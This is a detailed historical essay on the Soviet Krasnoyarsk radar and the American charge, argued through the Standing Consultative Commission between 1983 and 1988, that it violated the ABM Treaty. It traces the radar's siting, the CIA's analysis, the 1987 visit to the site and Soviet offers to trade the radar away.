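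The radar was more useful for tracking satellites than its critics thought. The Federation of American Scientists estimated, from the location and orientation of comparable American radars, that it could track fewer than 10 percent of the satellites in orbit, and that the radars around Moscow already covered those. That percentage looks too low. Any satellite 1,000 kilometers up whose orbit took it beyond about 45 degrees north would eventually pass through the 110-degree fan of a Daryal radar at Yeniseysk. This includes satellites that pass near the poles, as many reconnaissance satellites do. But the same radar facing south would have covered every satellite at that altitude whose orbit went beyond about 28 degrees, so the direction it faced was a strange choice for a general survey of space.

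Soviet officials also said, more specifically, that the radar would track the flights and landings of their crewed spacecraft. Its location and field of view made it unsuited to this task. The two launch sites, Baikonur and Plesetsk, are both west of the radar and outside its view, although Gertz's article puts them to the east. Soviet crews at the time flew a few hundred kilometers up, in orbits that went no farther north than about 52 degrees, so they would at most have crossed the southern edge of the radar's coverage. In the secret American report that Gertz saw, analysts reached the same conclusion and added that the radar would not have improved Soviet coverage even of flights with orbits reaching 70 degrees.

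### The doubters

The fullest Western argument against the American charge appeared in March 1984 in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, which John Pike and Jonathan Rich prepared. They considered four possible purposes for the radar and rejected three.

They thought the location was so bad for early warning that "late warning radar" would be a better name. Submarine missiles aimed at eastern Siberia would stay below the radar's horizon for their whole flight. A station at Tiksi, on the Arctic coast, would have given several more minutes' notice of missiles coming over the pole, and one at Komsomolsk-on-Amur would have covered the Pacific. They did not accept the difficulty of building in remote places as an excuse, since ships already supplied Tiksi and a very large radar already stood at Komsomolsk. The station's coverage was too small for routine satellite tracking. It was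 also poorly suited to missile defense, because it had one face where the radars of the American Safeguard system had four, and it was hundreds of kilometers from the missile silos it was supposed to defend.

The remaining possibility was that the radar supported anti-satellite weapons. The existing Soviet interceptor chased its target around the earth for up to three hours, which gave the target time to dodge. A heat-seeking version had achieved one qualified success in six tests. Pike and Rich argued that Soviet engineers were now working on an interceptor that would climb straight to its target and reach it within perhaps 30 minutes, while the satellite was still over Soviet territory. A large ground radar could guide it. The treaty allowed radars for tracking objects in space, whatever the reason for tracking them, so such a station would have been legal and Moscow's explanation would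 have been true.

This was a cleverer defense of the radar than any the Soviet government offered. However, Pike and Rich complained that others had inferred a missile defense by eliminating the alternatives, then used the same method themselves. They had no direct evidence that the station had anything to do with anti-satellite weapons. They also relied on published sources. They knew that the radar resembled the one at Pechora, but they took both for small versions of the missile-defense radar at Pushkino, and they did not consider the tilt of the antennas, which was then secret.

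British officials had better information and were cautious for other reasons. They asked Washington for its intelligence and sent back a preliminary report at the end of January 1985. According to Gelb, it called the Soviet explanation "plausible" and battle management "unlikely". Fairhall, in *Reagan’s brolly; Gorbachev’s Galoshes*, thought that the Foreign Office doubted the violation more out of concern for arms control than out of confidence in Moscow's assurances. Gelb's article, which relies on Administration officials for its account of the doubters, supports this view. According to the article, even the British and American officials who would not rule out space tracking thought that the radar was most likely for early warning and that its builders had avoided the coast because of the terrain, so "plausible" seems to have meant only that they could not disprove the Soviet explanation.

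Opinion outside government shifted against the Soviet claim during 1985. In April, the physicist Michael Lewis wrote in The Christian Science Monitor (*Krasnoyarsk radar*) that the station was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. A month later, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) reported that several outside specialists agreed with the State Department that the radar was the wrong kind for space tracking and in the wrong place. By January 1986, many critics of President Reagan's arms control policy accepted that the radar broke the treaty, according to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986).

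Asia Times attributes the change to the progress of construction, which made the radar's main function increasingly clear. That can't be the whole reason, because the radar's shape and tilt were already clear in the first pictures. The press reports of 1985 probably mattered as much. They gave outsiders an ordinary motive for the choice of site, which was to avoid the difficulty of building and maintaining a station on frozen ground. A critic of Reagan could now concede that the Soviet Union had cheated without having to believe that it was preparing to defend the whole country against missiles.

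### The CIA's explanation

The CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar: Closing the Final Gap in Coverage for Ballistic Missile Early Warning* (1986) sets out this motive. Its analysts concluded that the radar's primary mission was to detect and track ballistic missiles. The radar closed the last gap in a network of new phased arrays and older Hen Houses. Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* introduces a collection that reprints the study's summary, dated June 19, 1986.

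The analysts also answered the objection about late warning. They thought the designers had accepted less warning time in return for better predictions of where warheads would land. A radar predicts a landing point by measuring a warhead's position and speed and calculating the rest of its path, so a small error matters more when more of the path remains. An error of ten meters a second in the measured speed shifts the predicted point by roughly twelve kilometers if the warhead has twenty minutes left to fly, but by only six if it has ten. A radar far inland makes its measurements later and so predicts better. The inland site shortened the time available for tracking, but the analysts judged it still comparable to that of the other Soviet warning radars.

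This finding weakened an argument that senior officials in Washington had made to Gelb. They said early warning made little sense at Yeniseysk because a radar there would give about 16 minutes of warning of a submarine-launched missile, compared with 22 from a coastal radar. Sixteen minutes would still have been worth having in a direction where the Soviet Union had no radar. Gertz reported that the secret 1984 study had ruled out early warning for the same reason, but he may have overstated this, because the study also listed the gap in warning coverage among its reasons for rejecting the Soviet explanation.

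The CIA attributed the choice of Yeniseysk specifically to the logistics of construction and maintenance and to building and running costs. The Soviet evidence supports this explanation better than the CIA's point about accuracy. In Colonel General Votintsev's account of the choice, nobody argues for the inland site because a radar there would predict landing points more precisely. The CIA may have credited the planners with a technical reason for a decision they made to save money.

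The Soviet record fully matches the CIA's account of the radar's purpose. Six months after the study, Katayev (1986) wrote in an internal note that the antenna faced into Soviet territory to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. He also noted that the Americans had received many space-related explanations for the radar and were disputing them.

Most Americans could not read the CIA's reasoning, because the study was still secret. As late as September 1987, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* began by saying that nobody in the country knew why the radar was there. It pointed out that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally. That was close to the real reason, which was that one inland station was cheaper than two on the coast.

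### A photograph from a commercial satellite

Until 1987 the public had to take the American government's word for what its satellites had seen. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the radar from Space Media Network, a Swedish company that sold satellite images. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the picture appeared to confirm the American charge. News organizations had only recently begun to use such pictures. According to NOVA's *Spy Photos That Made History*, ABC News was the first to confirm a major story with commercial satellite images, during the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

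Those images came from the French satellite SPOT, which, as *Peacekeeping Satellites* explains, could separate objects ten meters apart. The receiver building at Krasnoyarsk would be nine or ten pixels long in such an image. The image could show two large buildings, the distance between them and roughly which way they faced. The tilt would be barely detectable, since the top of an 86-meter face leaning back 20 degrees is only about 31 meters behind its foot. American reconnaissance satellites were far sharper and, according to the Los Angeles Times, could pick out objects about ten centimeters across.

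The commercial picture confirmed the radar's existence and location, which Moscow had never denied. A radar in that place was legal for tracking satellites but illegal for early warning or missile defense, and a ten-meter picture couldn't show which purpose it served. The picture was still useful because people who distrusted the Reagan administration could now check part of the government's account for themselves.

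### Early warning or battle management

After American officials agreed that the radar broke the treaty, they still disagreed about how much the violation mattered. A warning radar in a cheap but illegal place would have limited military effect, but a radar for directing interceptors could be the start of a nationwide defense, which the treaty existed to prevent.

The Pentagon stressed the more alarming possibility. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that radars of this kind "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense", and his department said that the station might be a "long lead time element" in an eventual nationwide defense. Officials who shared this view told reporters that the station could help defend the missile fields of southern Siberia. There were no interceptors near it, but the officials said it could pass its tracks to smaller radars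 beside interceptors that the Soviet Union might deploy later. Gertz's sources pointed to six new silos around the country, which they believed were sites for one such type of radar, the Flat Twin.

In Congress the charge also became part of the argument over whether to have arms control at all. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed them, Senate conservatives had demanded the administration's 1984 report on violations to prove Soviet deception and justify shelving arms control. Senior officials were somewhat more careful. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Gelb that they were unanimous about the violation but that experts differed over battle management. Still, the consensus among senior officials, including Adelman, was that the site was more probably a step toward a nationwide defense than an early-warning station.

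The CIA was more skeptical. Kaplan described a classified 1984 agency report that concluded the radar was not for missile defense, because it pointed the wrong way for missiles launched from the United States, worked at a frequency that nuclear explosions would disturb, and had one face where Soviet missile-defense radars had four. The argument about direction is the weakest, because missiles from the American fields in North Dakota, Montana and Wyoming would have approached from between 10 and 17 degrees east of north, well away from the center of the radar's view at 40 degrees but still inside it.

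The tilt also does little to show whether the radar was for early warning or battle management. The National Photographic Interpretation Center measured 25 degrees on the Dog House and Cat House radars near Moscow, which it considered battle-management radars, and 30 degrees on the radar at Pushkino. Krasnoyarsk's 20 degrees matched the warning radars, but a five-degree difference would hardly have prevented it from following warheads toward a target.

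The point about nuclear explosions was more serious. Postol (2022), in slides on Russia's present radars, shows how X-rays and gamma rays from an explosion high above the earth ionize the air at 60 to 80 kilometers, which then absorbs radar signals, especially at lower frequencies. A radar looking toward the horizon sends its beam through that layer at a shallow angle, so the beam passes through a great deal of it. An attacker could therefore blind the station without hitting it, just when a defense would need it most.

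Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, raised the same problem in a written reply to Senator William Proxmire that became public in January 1986. He wrote that large phased arrays were fixed installations, open to direct attack and to this kind of blackout, and that there would always be doubt about the value of a defense that depended on a few "potentially quite vulnerable" sites. He confirmed that the intelligence agencies were divided, writing that the radars seemed "less suitable for ABM battle management to some analysts than to other analysts".

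But Gates also told Proxmire that the CIA "remains concerned" that the Soviet Union could deploy a widespread missile defense. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin had told the Senate the previous June that tracks from the radar could "feed an ABM system", but that this did not necessarily mean Moscow intended to build one. The Pentagon replied to the point about vulnerability that the Soviet Union could add protection and interceptors later. That was possible, but no photograph could have disproved a claim about what might be added in the future.

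A CIA report of October 1991, also in Smith's collection, found the Flat Twin radar much less capable than analysts had believed. The Soviet Union would have needed about 500 to 570 of these radars to defend Moscow and 40 other important areas. The report cited this as further reason to think a rapid nationwide deployment with the Flat Twin unlikely. Without such a deployment, an early-warning station would have had almost nothing to pass its tracks to.

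Some of the disagreement was about things nobody could observe. Fairhall pointed out that a change in signal-analysis software could make a phased array part of a missile defense, and that this was as true of the American warning radar at Fylingdales in England as of Krasnoyarsk. Lewis thought the Soviet Union might have wanted the radar for warning in the near term and as an option for defending some of its land-based missiles if more accurate American submarine missiles came to threaten them. The evidence on how the site was chosen does not support that idea, but even if the government built the radar there only to save money, it would still have had the option.

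## 1983 to 1987: the dispute in the Standing Consultative Commission

About two months after an American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States complained about it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private American-Soviet body for disputes under the ABM Treaty. The Soviet delegation answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and four years later the two governments were still repeating their positions. The commission kept its proceedings secret, so most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from two secret American reports that a newspaper obtained and from instructions that the American government later declassified. As a result, the Soviet delegates' statements are known mainly through quotations that American officials selected.

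### What the two commissioners said

The commission was working badly before the radar came up. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on how the two governments used the commission, writes that the new Reagan administration put off the session due in March 1981 until May 27, partly because officials could not agree on whether to keep using the commission at all. That October the Soviet delegation answered an American question about where the Soviet Union was putting its large phased-array radars, saying that the choice of sites took account of "technical and practical considerations". Everard does not name the stations that worried the Americans, and Washington did not yet know about Yeniseysk, where crews had probably started work some months earlier. But the answer fairly describes why the General Staff had chosen Yeniseysk. In September 1982 the two sides deadlocked over whether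 the Soviet Union had secretly deployed a banned missile, the SS-16, at Plesetsk.

Everard dates the first exchange on the Krasnoyarsk radar to the session of September 1983. The American commissioner was General Richard Ellis, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, and his Soviet counterpart was Viktor Starodubov. According to the secret American report of 1984, which Gertz obtained and quoted, Ellis told Starodubov that the radar broke the rule against building warning radars away from the border, and asked for a halt to construction until the two governments had resolved the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the Soviet Union did not build such radars "unless they are in compliance with the ABM Treaty".

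According to Everard, the Americans demanded dismantling from the start, but Gertz's version is more likely to be right, because the report he quoted dates from within about a year of the meeting. His version also fits the Americans' public complaint, in a fact sheet of January 1984, that Moscow had not met their "requests to cease these activities" (Reagan Library, 1984). Dismantling became the American demand later, and Everard may have mistakenly dated it to 1983.

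Moscow could have agreed to a halt much more easily. The treaty did not specify whether a half-built warning radar counted as deployed, so the Soviet side could have stopped work, kept to its explanation and maintained that it had never deployed anything.

Starodubov then gave reasons, and the Soviet delegation later added more. In the table, the exchange about the "electrical axis" comes from the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions that Reagan approved for the treaty's review conference in 1988. The other exchanges date from 1983 and come from Gertz.

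| Soviet statement | American reply |
|---|---|
| The radar has the "specific mission" of tracking objects in outer space | It resembles stations that the Soviet side itself had called warning radars, and it fills an obvious gap in Soviet warning coverage |
| It will follow the flights and landings of crewed Soviet spacecraft | It cannot observe them entering orbit or landing, and it has no practical use in future crewed programs |
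| It will help verify that both countries keep their obligations in space | It cannot contribute "in any meaningful way" to checking American compliance with any agreement |
| Its "electrical axis" will point at a different elevation from the antenna face | The face is still set for watching the horizon at long range |

Ellis also said that the radar would be able to track ballistic missiles and perform ABM functions. Neither point helped to establish its purpose, because a lawful space-tracking radar might have had the same abilities.

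The Soviet claim about crewed spacecraft was a mistake, because American analysts could check it against a map and found that it was false. A claim that the station simply tracked objects in space would have been harder to refute, since it could track some. In its 1988 instructions, the State Department conceded that the radar might follow satellites in medium and high orbits when they entered its view, though this would seldom happen and other Soviet radars were better at it. By then the American side was rejecting the claim that the station was *exclusively* for space tracking.

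Starodubov's point about verification was shrewder. Agreed Statement F exempted radars for verification as well as radars for space tracking, so he could fall back on the verification exemption if the Americans refuted the space-tracking claim. They eventually answered that the station would be unable to track the first orbit of any satellite then launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the launch site for American reconnaissance satellites.

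The remark about the electrical axis was a reply to the argument that the antenna faces tilted too low for a satellite radar. The Soviet side was right that the tilt did not fix the direction of the beam, but steering the beam away from the direction a face points reduces the usable antenna area. From 40 degrees off to one side, a flat face appears only about three-quarters as wide (cos 40° = 0.77). Engineers who expected to point the beam mostly upward would have leaned the face back to avoid this loss. The exchange probably took place after 1983, because Gertz's list of Ellis's points does not include the tilt, and the National Photographic Interpretation Center reported its measurement in 1984.

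Later sessions seem to have added little else. *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (Gertz, 1986) quoted a second secret report, from December 1985, in which American officials complained that "no corrective action" had followed their request. Reagan repeated the complaint almost word for word in his March 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. The Soviet side asked for an extra session in July 1986, but wanted to discuss Reagan's decision to stop observing the two SALT agreements on offensive missiles. That December, when Katayev privately conceded the breach, the official Soviet position was still that the radar was for space tracking.

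### What Washington held back

As Gertz quotes him, Ellis cited "numerous physical similarities" to other Soviet radars but apparently gave no measurements, such as heights or lengths. He probably left them out because precise dimensions would have shown the Soviet side how sharp American satellite pictures were, although none of the published papers gives the reason.

Washington may also have been protecting a second source. In an account that is partly conjecture, Everard writes that a Jumpseat satellite, which listened for Soviet radar signals, picked up test transmissions from the site around the end of May 1983, and that analysts at the National Security Agency would have recognized their importance. A camera satellite launched on June 20 found the building in July. If Everard is right, the signals explain why the Americans finally looked at Yeniseysk, and mentioning them would have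 revealed to Moscow that satellites could detect such tests.

In a related dispute over missile tests, it was much harder to prove a violation without revealing how it had been detected. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade each side to encode the radio signals from its missile tests when this impeded verification. When the Americans complained, the Soviet side asked which channels they needed to read. Everard points out that an honest answer would have revealed which channels the United States was intercepting, and so helped Soviet engineers avoid interception. Washington also left a charge about the payload of a submarine missile out of its public report of December 1985. According to Gertz's sources, the administration withheld it because the detection had involved sensitive equipment. There is no record of a comparable problem with the radar.

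Holding back evidence about the radar did the Americans little harm in the commission, because the Soviet government already knew what it was building. Members of Congress, allied governments and the public did need the evidence, but the finding of January 1984 gave them only the words "siting, orientation, and capability", with no measurements.

In December 1986 Lord Kennet asked the British government whether the United States had raised the radar's purpose in the commission. Baroness Young answered that the commission's proceedings were confidential, but that the Americans had raised the radar "on various occasions" without a satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). Reagan had stated publicly almost three years earlier that the United States had raised the radar in the commission.

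### The public charges

The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote about the radar in the New York Post on July 27, 1983, before the commission had discussed it. Nine days later, Manfred Hamm complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the administration had been "strangely silent." He argued that the United States should abrogate the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence.

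Congress had meanwhile told the president to report on Soviet compliance. In his first report, on January 23, 1984, Reagan covered seven issues and found that the radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty. In the next, which the Reagan Library (1985) dates to February 1, he dropped "almost certainly." The administration did not publish its reason for the change, but in March 1987 it said that continuing construction and "the absence of credible alternative explanations" had strengthened its view of the radar's purpose. The measurements of 1984 probably also helped. It was reasonable to count the lack of a credible explanation as evidence, since the Soviet government was in the best position to provide one.

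The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, an outside panel appointed by the president, was harsher in the report it sent Reagan in December 1983. The White House withheld the report until October 1984, then released a summary under pressure from conservative Republican senators, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. The committee accused the Soviet Union of "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined, and the radar was the most serious charge. It also criticized the Standing Consultative Commission, writing that "near total reliance on secret diplomacy" had been largely ineffective. The committee was hardly neutral on the process, since Everard notes that nine of its twelve members sat on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had campaigned against SALT II.

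Both sides in the Washington debate leaked. In August 1985 Gertz published the 1983 exchange between Ellis and Starodubov in the Washington Times, while a spokesman for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency declined to discuss it because such exchanges were "highly confidential". In February 1986 Gertz published parts of the December 1985 report. The skeptical 1984 CIA report that Kaplan described, which undercut the Pentagon's version of the threat, had reached the press through the National Journal. According to Everard, the Soviet side complained to the commission about the loss of privacy.

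When details of the December 1985 report appeared in the press, the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. Moscow did not argue publicly about antennas.

By 1987 hardly anyone in Congress defended the Soviet position. On February 17 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called the radar a clear violation and demanded its dismantling. The House voted 416 to 0 on May 6 to recognize the violation, and the Senate repeated its demand in September (Reagan, 1987, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*). The votes did not prove anything about the radar's purpose, but opponents of Reagan's arms policy had voted with his supporters, so Moscow could no longer hope that American politics would lead Washington to drop the complaint.

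### Why the talks could not settle it

Settling the dispute required deciding what the radar was for, but the commission had no power to find facts and no neutral members. Ellis presented an analysis of the station's shape and position, while Starodubov offered assurances. An arbitrator would probably have rejected the Soviet claim about crewed spacecraft quickly. In the commission, the Soviet side could lose an argument without consequence and move on to another explanation.

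A visit might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but the treaty gave neither side a right to one. A US congressional delegation did visit the site in September 1987, but at the Soviet government's invitation and outside the commission.

Every outcome in the commission needed the agreement of the accused government, so even overwhelming evidence would not have produced a ruling. If the Soviet Union had admitted that the Yeniseysk radar was illegal, it would have had to write the radar off and either pay for a more expensive station on the permafrost at Norilsk or leave the gap in its radar coverage open. Everard cites a former Soviet general, Boris Surikov, who put the cost of the Yeniseysk radar at roughly 350 million rubles and that of a Norilsk station at about a billion.

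Starodubov's statement about spacecraft stayed private for almost two years, which spared the Soviet side the embarrassment of a bad answer. If he had made it to the press in 1983, physicists could have used a globe to show that it was wrong. The main benefit of privacy was the chance to back down quietly, but the Soviet side had lost that chance by January 1984, because the charge was already public and any halt to construction would have looked like a confession.

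The American commissioner had little room to find a way around this. He worked from instructions that several agencies had to approve, and the agencies disagreed about what to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described three positions in March 1985:

- The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations" by the United States.
- The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to clear up the old charges before signing anything new.
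- The State Department wanted to write clearer language into future treaties.

Ellis could not have put any of these to Starodubov as a proposal to resolve the case. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) shows that on September 28 officials were still circulating questions about the American instructions for a session due to open on October 9. A note filed with the document excuses a delay by describing the executive branch as "incapable last week (and this weekend) of dealing with this issue anyway".

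By 1988 Washington's instructions gave the delegates almost no discretion. The directive for that year's review conference required them to deliver the main statements as Washington had written them and to ask permission before making any substantive change. They were to avoid technical discussions and debates about the precise legal meaning of the treaty's articles, and they were not to ask the Soviet side for information except about how it would correct its violations. These rules applied to a single conference, and no comparable instructions are available for Ellis's meetings in 1983. However, the 1988 rules show that Washington had by then given up on learning anything from Soviet answers.

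Soviet crews kept building throughout, and the outside of the station appeared complete in 1986. On October 23, 1987, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he was imposing a one-year moratorium on construction, which was close to what Ellis had requested four years earlier. By then the remaining work was indoors, and Reagan told Congress that it would be hard to tell whether it had stopped. The treaty had no provision for freezing a disputed project while the parties argued, so the side that was building benefited from delay.

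### Who was to blame

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense, thought the commission was the wrong place for the case. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," he told the Los Angeles Times. "The problem is violations." He and Paul Nitze, the administration's chief arms adviser, also disputed that the commission had a good record in the 1970s, arguing that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviet Union had already done. Reagan offered more recent evidence for their side in March 1987, when he wrote that Moscow had not corrected any of the SALT II violations the United States had been raising for three years.

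The commission's defenders included Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner who had testified on its record before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979, and Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment. In a 1985 passage that Everard quotes, they blamed the governments in the capitals for the trouble. When friction inside the American government is pronounced, they wrote, "instructions tend to become increasingly rigid", and if the agencies cannot agree on a proposal, the commissioner is not free to suggest one. They returned to the subject in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon 1988). *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, went further, accusing opponents of SALT inside the administration of having "essentially destroyed" the one body that might confirm or disprove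 the charges.

That last claim overstates what the commission could do, since it had never been able to confirm or disprove anything. The complaints it resolved in the 1970s had been easy to answer, whereas at Krasnoyarsk the explanation was false and stopping construction was expensive. Perle's distinction between ambiguities and violations fits this case better than most of the others on the administration's list. But in September 1983 the Americans could not yet know that Moscow would refuse to halt, so it was sensible to raise the matter in the commission.

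The commission's defenders have good evidence from other disputes in the same years. In June 1985, during the radar dispute, the two sides agreed on a common understanding about running air-defense radars during missile-defense tests. The commission could still produce agreements when little was at stake and the delegates had instructions to settle. According to Everard, the administration did not mention this understanding in its report that December and continued to charge the Soviet Union with probable violations. The State Department justified this in its instructions by arguing that the understanding covered only tests with missiles in flight and not two other kinds of joint operation.

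The SS-16 case is more awkward for the administration. In late 1985 American intelligence saw the Soviets moving missile equipment out of Plesetsk, and many analysts concluded that the disputed missiles were leaving. In the 1970s Washington would have considered the complaint resolved, but in the secret report that Gertz obtained, officials treated the removal as evidence that the missiles had been there. American pressure may not have caused the withdrawal, because by Kaplan's account the SS-16 had failed its tests and had not flown for ten years. But the American response still gave the Soviets less reason to give up anything quietly.

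The United States was also researching its own defense against ballistic missiles. Reagan had announced this program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar. Critics told Gertz that the complaints about Soviet violations were preparation for amending the treaty so that the program could go ahead. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986), some officials hoped Moscow would become less willing to compromise, which would free the United States from arms limits altogether.

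The program does not explain the charge, which was true and which senators backed by 93 to 2, but it better explains what the Americans refused to discuss. After the dispute over the SA-5 anti-aircraft radar, the commission had agreed on the meaning of a vague phrase in the treaty, and it might have done the same for space tracking. The Soviet side proposed classifying radars by their technical characteristics, and the Americans had once offered to exchange such data. But in 1988 Washington told its delegation not to repeat the offer. If the Soviets raised their proposal, the delegates were to answer that comparing radars by features visible to satellites gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about which were for missile defense and which for early warning. They were also to accept no constraints beyond those already in the treaty. A government planning to test new defenses had an obvious interest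 in avoiding such constraints.

An agreed definition would probably not have settled the dispute, because the radar would have been a violation under any honest one, and Moscow would have had to sign it. The Soviet government also had reasons to worry about the American missile defense program. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, its negotiators insisted on confining the research to the laboratory, a limit Reagan considered stricter than the treaty's. That same year, Soviet crews finished the exterior of the Krasnoyarsk station, which violated the treaty.

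## 1987 and 1988: a visit to the site, offers to trade, and the question of material breach

By the end of 1986 an official in Moscow had written that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government did not admit this publicly for almost three more years. In the meantime it let foreigners photograph the station, stopped work on it and offered several times to give it up for something in return. The Reagan administration argued over whether the violation was serious enough to free the United States from the treaty.

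### Two Soviet papers

On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Central Committee's defense department, went point by point through a speech that Robert Gates of the CIA had given in San Francisco the month before. Gates had called the radar a violation, and Katayev agreed. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that building the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty" because its antenna faced the interior. Katayev was taking for granted that the radar was for early warning, since Article VI(b) covers only early-warning radars and a station for tracking satellites could not have contradicted it, whichever way it faced.

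Eleven months later the men in charge of Soviet arms policy still treated the radar as something to trade. Six of them signed a paper dated November 21, 1987, shortly before a summit in Washington, which the translation titles *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They included Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB. They neither admitted the violation nor argued that the radar was for space tracking. Instead they complained about two American radars abroad, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and listed what Moscow might offer:

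- It had already proposed mothballing all three stations and dropping the claims on both sides.
- It could stop work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same at Fylingdales and agreed to talks about its radars.
- As a "last resort", it could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

Moscow later offered the last of these in public. The ministers were willing to give up the radar if that would keep the United States in the treaty, which constrained Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. They also wrote of dismantling the equipment but not the buildings, a distinction the two governments argued about for most of 1988.

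### The visit of September 1987

Between these two papers, Moscow let Americans onto the site. The visit was the idea of Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who thought secrecy was helping the Pentagon exaggerate Soviet weapons. In February 1987 he had proposed showing Americans the laser test site at Sary Shagan. According to Hoffman, Central Committee staff objected that visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the committee refused. In early September Velikhov won permission to show them the radar instead. He brought members of Congress, journalists, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody tried to stop them.

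Three members of Congress and several of their staff made the trip, according to a Los Angeles Times editorial. The visitors thought the construction shoddy, which the editors said added little to what Americans already knew. The editors were more interested that the tour had taken place at all. They suggested it may have been a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything, and Soviet officials were already calling the station an embarrassment in private. The editors proposed that Soviet visitors should see Fylingdales in return.

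The visit did not change the administration's position. A year later Secretary of State George Shultz told Shevardnadze that the members of Congress had taken photographs and confirmed what Washington already knew, that the Soviet Union was building a large phased-array radar there, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States. Hoffman thinks that Velikhov's openness undercut both American propaganda and the Soviet lie. At Krasnoyarsk, though, the visitors found the building that Washington had described. The effect on American propaganda is easier to see at Sary Shagan, where American scientists in 1989 found feeble lasers instead of the weapon that the Pentagon had drawn.

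Watching the radar operate would have been the best test of its purpose, but the station was still years from regular operation when the visitors came. A warning radar has to sweep the horizon day and night, because a missile could come at any time. A radar that mainly follows known satellites can spend much of its time pointing at their predicted positions, often high in the sky. Once the radar was running, American listening satellites could in principle have detected the difference from the timing, direction and form of the pulses. General Robert Herres, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan in July 1988 that the Americans "simply don't know the characteristics of the radar" until it is on the air, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

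Waiting for that evidence would have suited Soviet officials, who had said the radar's purpose would become clear on completion. It would also have defeated the point of the treaty's rule, which was meant to give warning during a radar's construction.

In December 1987, American officials visited an electronics plant near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, to look at parts of a Flat Twin missile-defense radar that the Soviet Union had moved there from its test range. The treaty did not allow such radars at Gomel for any purpose, so the visitors could confirm the violation just by seeing the parts. When the case came up again in 1988, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, told Shevardnadze that the issue was the radar's location and not its purpose.

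### When construction stopped

When Gorbachev announced the one-year construction moratorium in October 1987, Shultz answered that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantlement. Some accounts misdate the halt to October 1988, when the declared year ended. In July 1988, White House staff wrote that the slowdown proclaimed the previous October was continuing, and listed October 24, 1988 as the end of the declared year (Heiser, Tobey and Linhard, in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*). Work did not resume then. At a meeting of experts in Geneva on October 31, 1988, a Soviet delegate spoke of the "continued suspension of construction" (*Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, 1988, in Foreign Relations of the United States).

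American documents called the halt a "slowdown", but on July 6 Powell told a meeting with Reagan that, according to the CIA, there was no serious work at the site and crews had not repaired damage from the previous year's weather.

### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet complaint about the two American radars had more substance than the claim about space tracking. The United States had older warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales when it signed the treaty in 1972, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased arrays. The new radar at Thule was operating by November 1987, and construction had begun at Fylingdales.

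Article VI(b) confined new warning radars to the edge of a country's own territory, and Greenland and England are not American territory. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, told Shultz that Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, had five radars in 1972, none a phased array. The new ones far exceeded the cap in Agreed Statement F. He said they could have been legal in Connecticut, but not at either of those sites.

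The State Department set out the American reply for its delegates in August 1988. It argued that the words "in the future" in Article VI(b) exempted the 1972 sites, not just the equipment then standing on them. It said the treaty had no rule against modernizing warning radars, so replacing an old radar with a better one at the same place was not a new deployment. It also said the rules were meant to keep powerful radars out of the interior of each country, and these radars were not in the interior of either. Finally, it pointed out that the Soviet side had itself claimed a right to modernize its warning network with phased arrays in several sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission.

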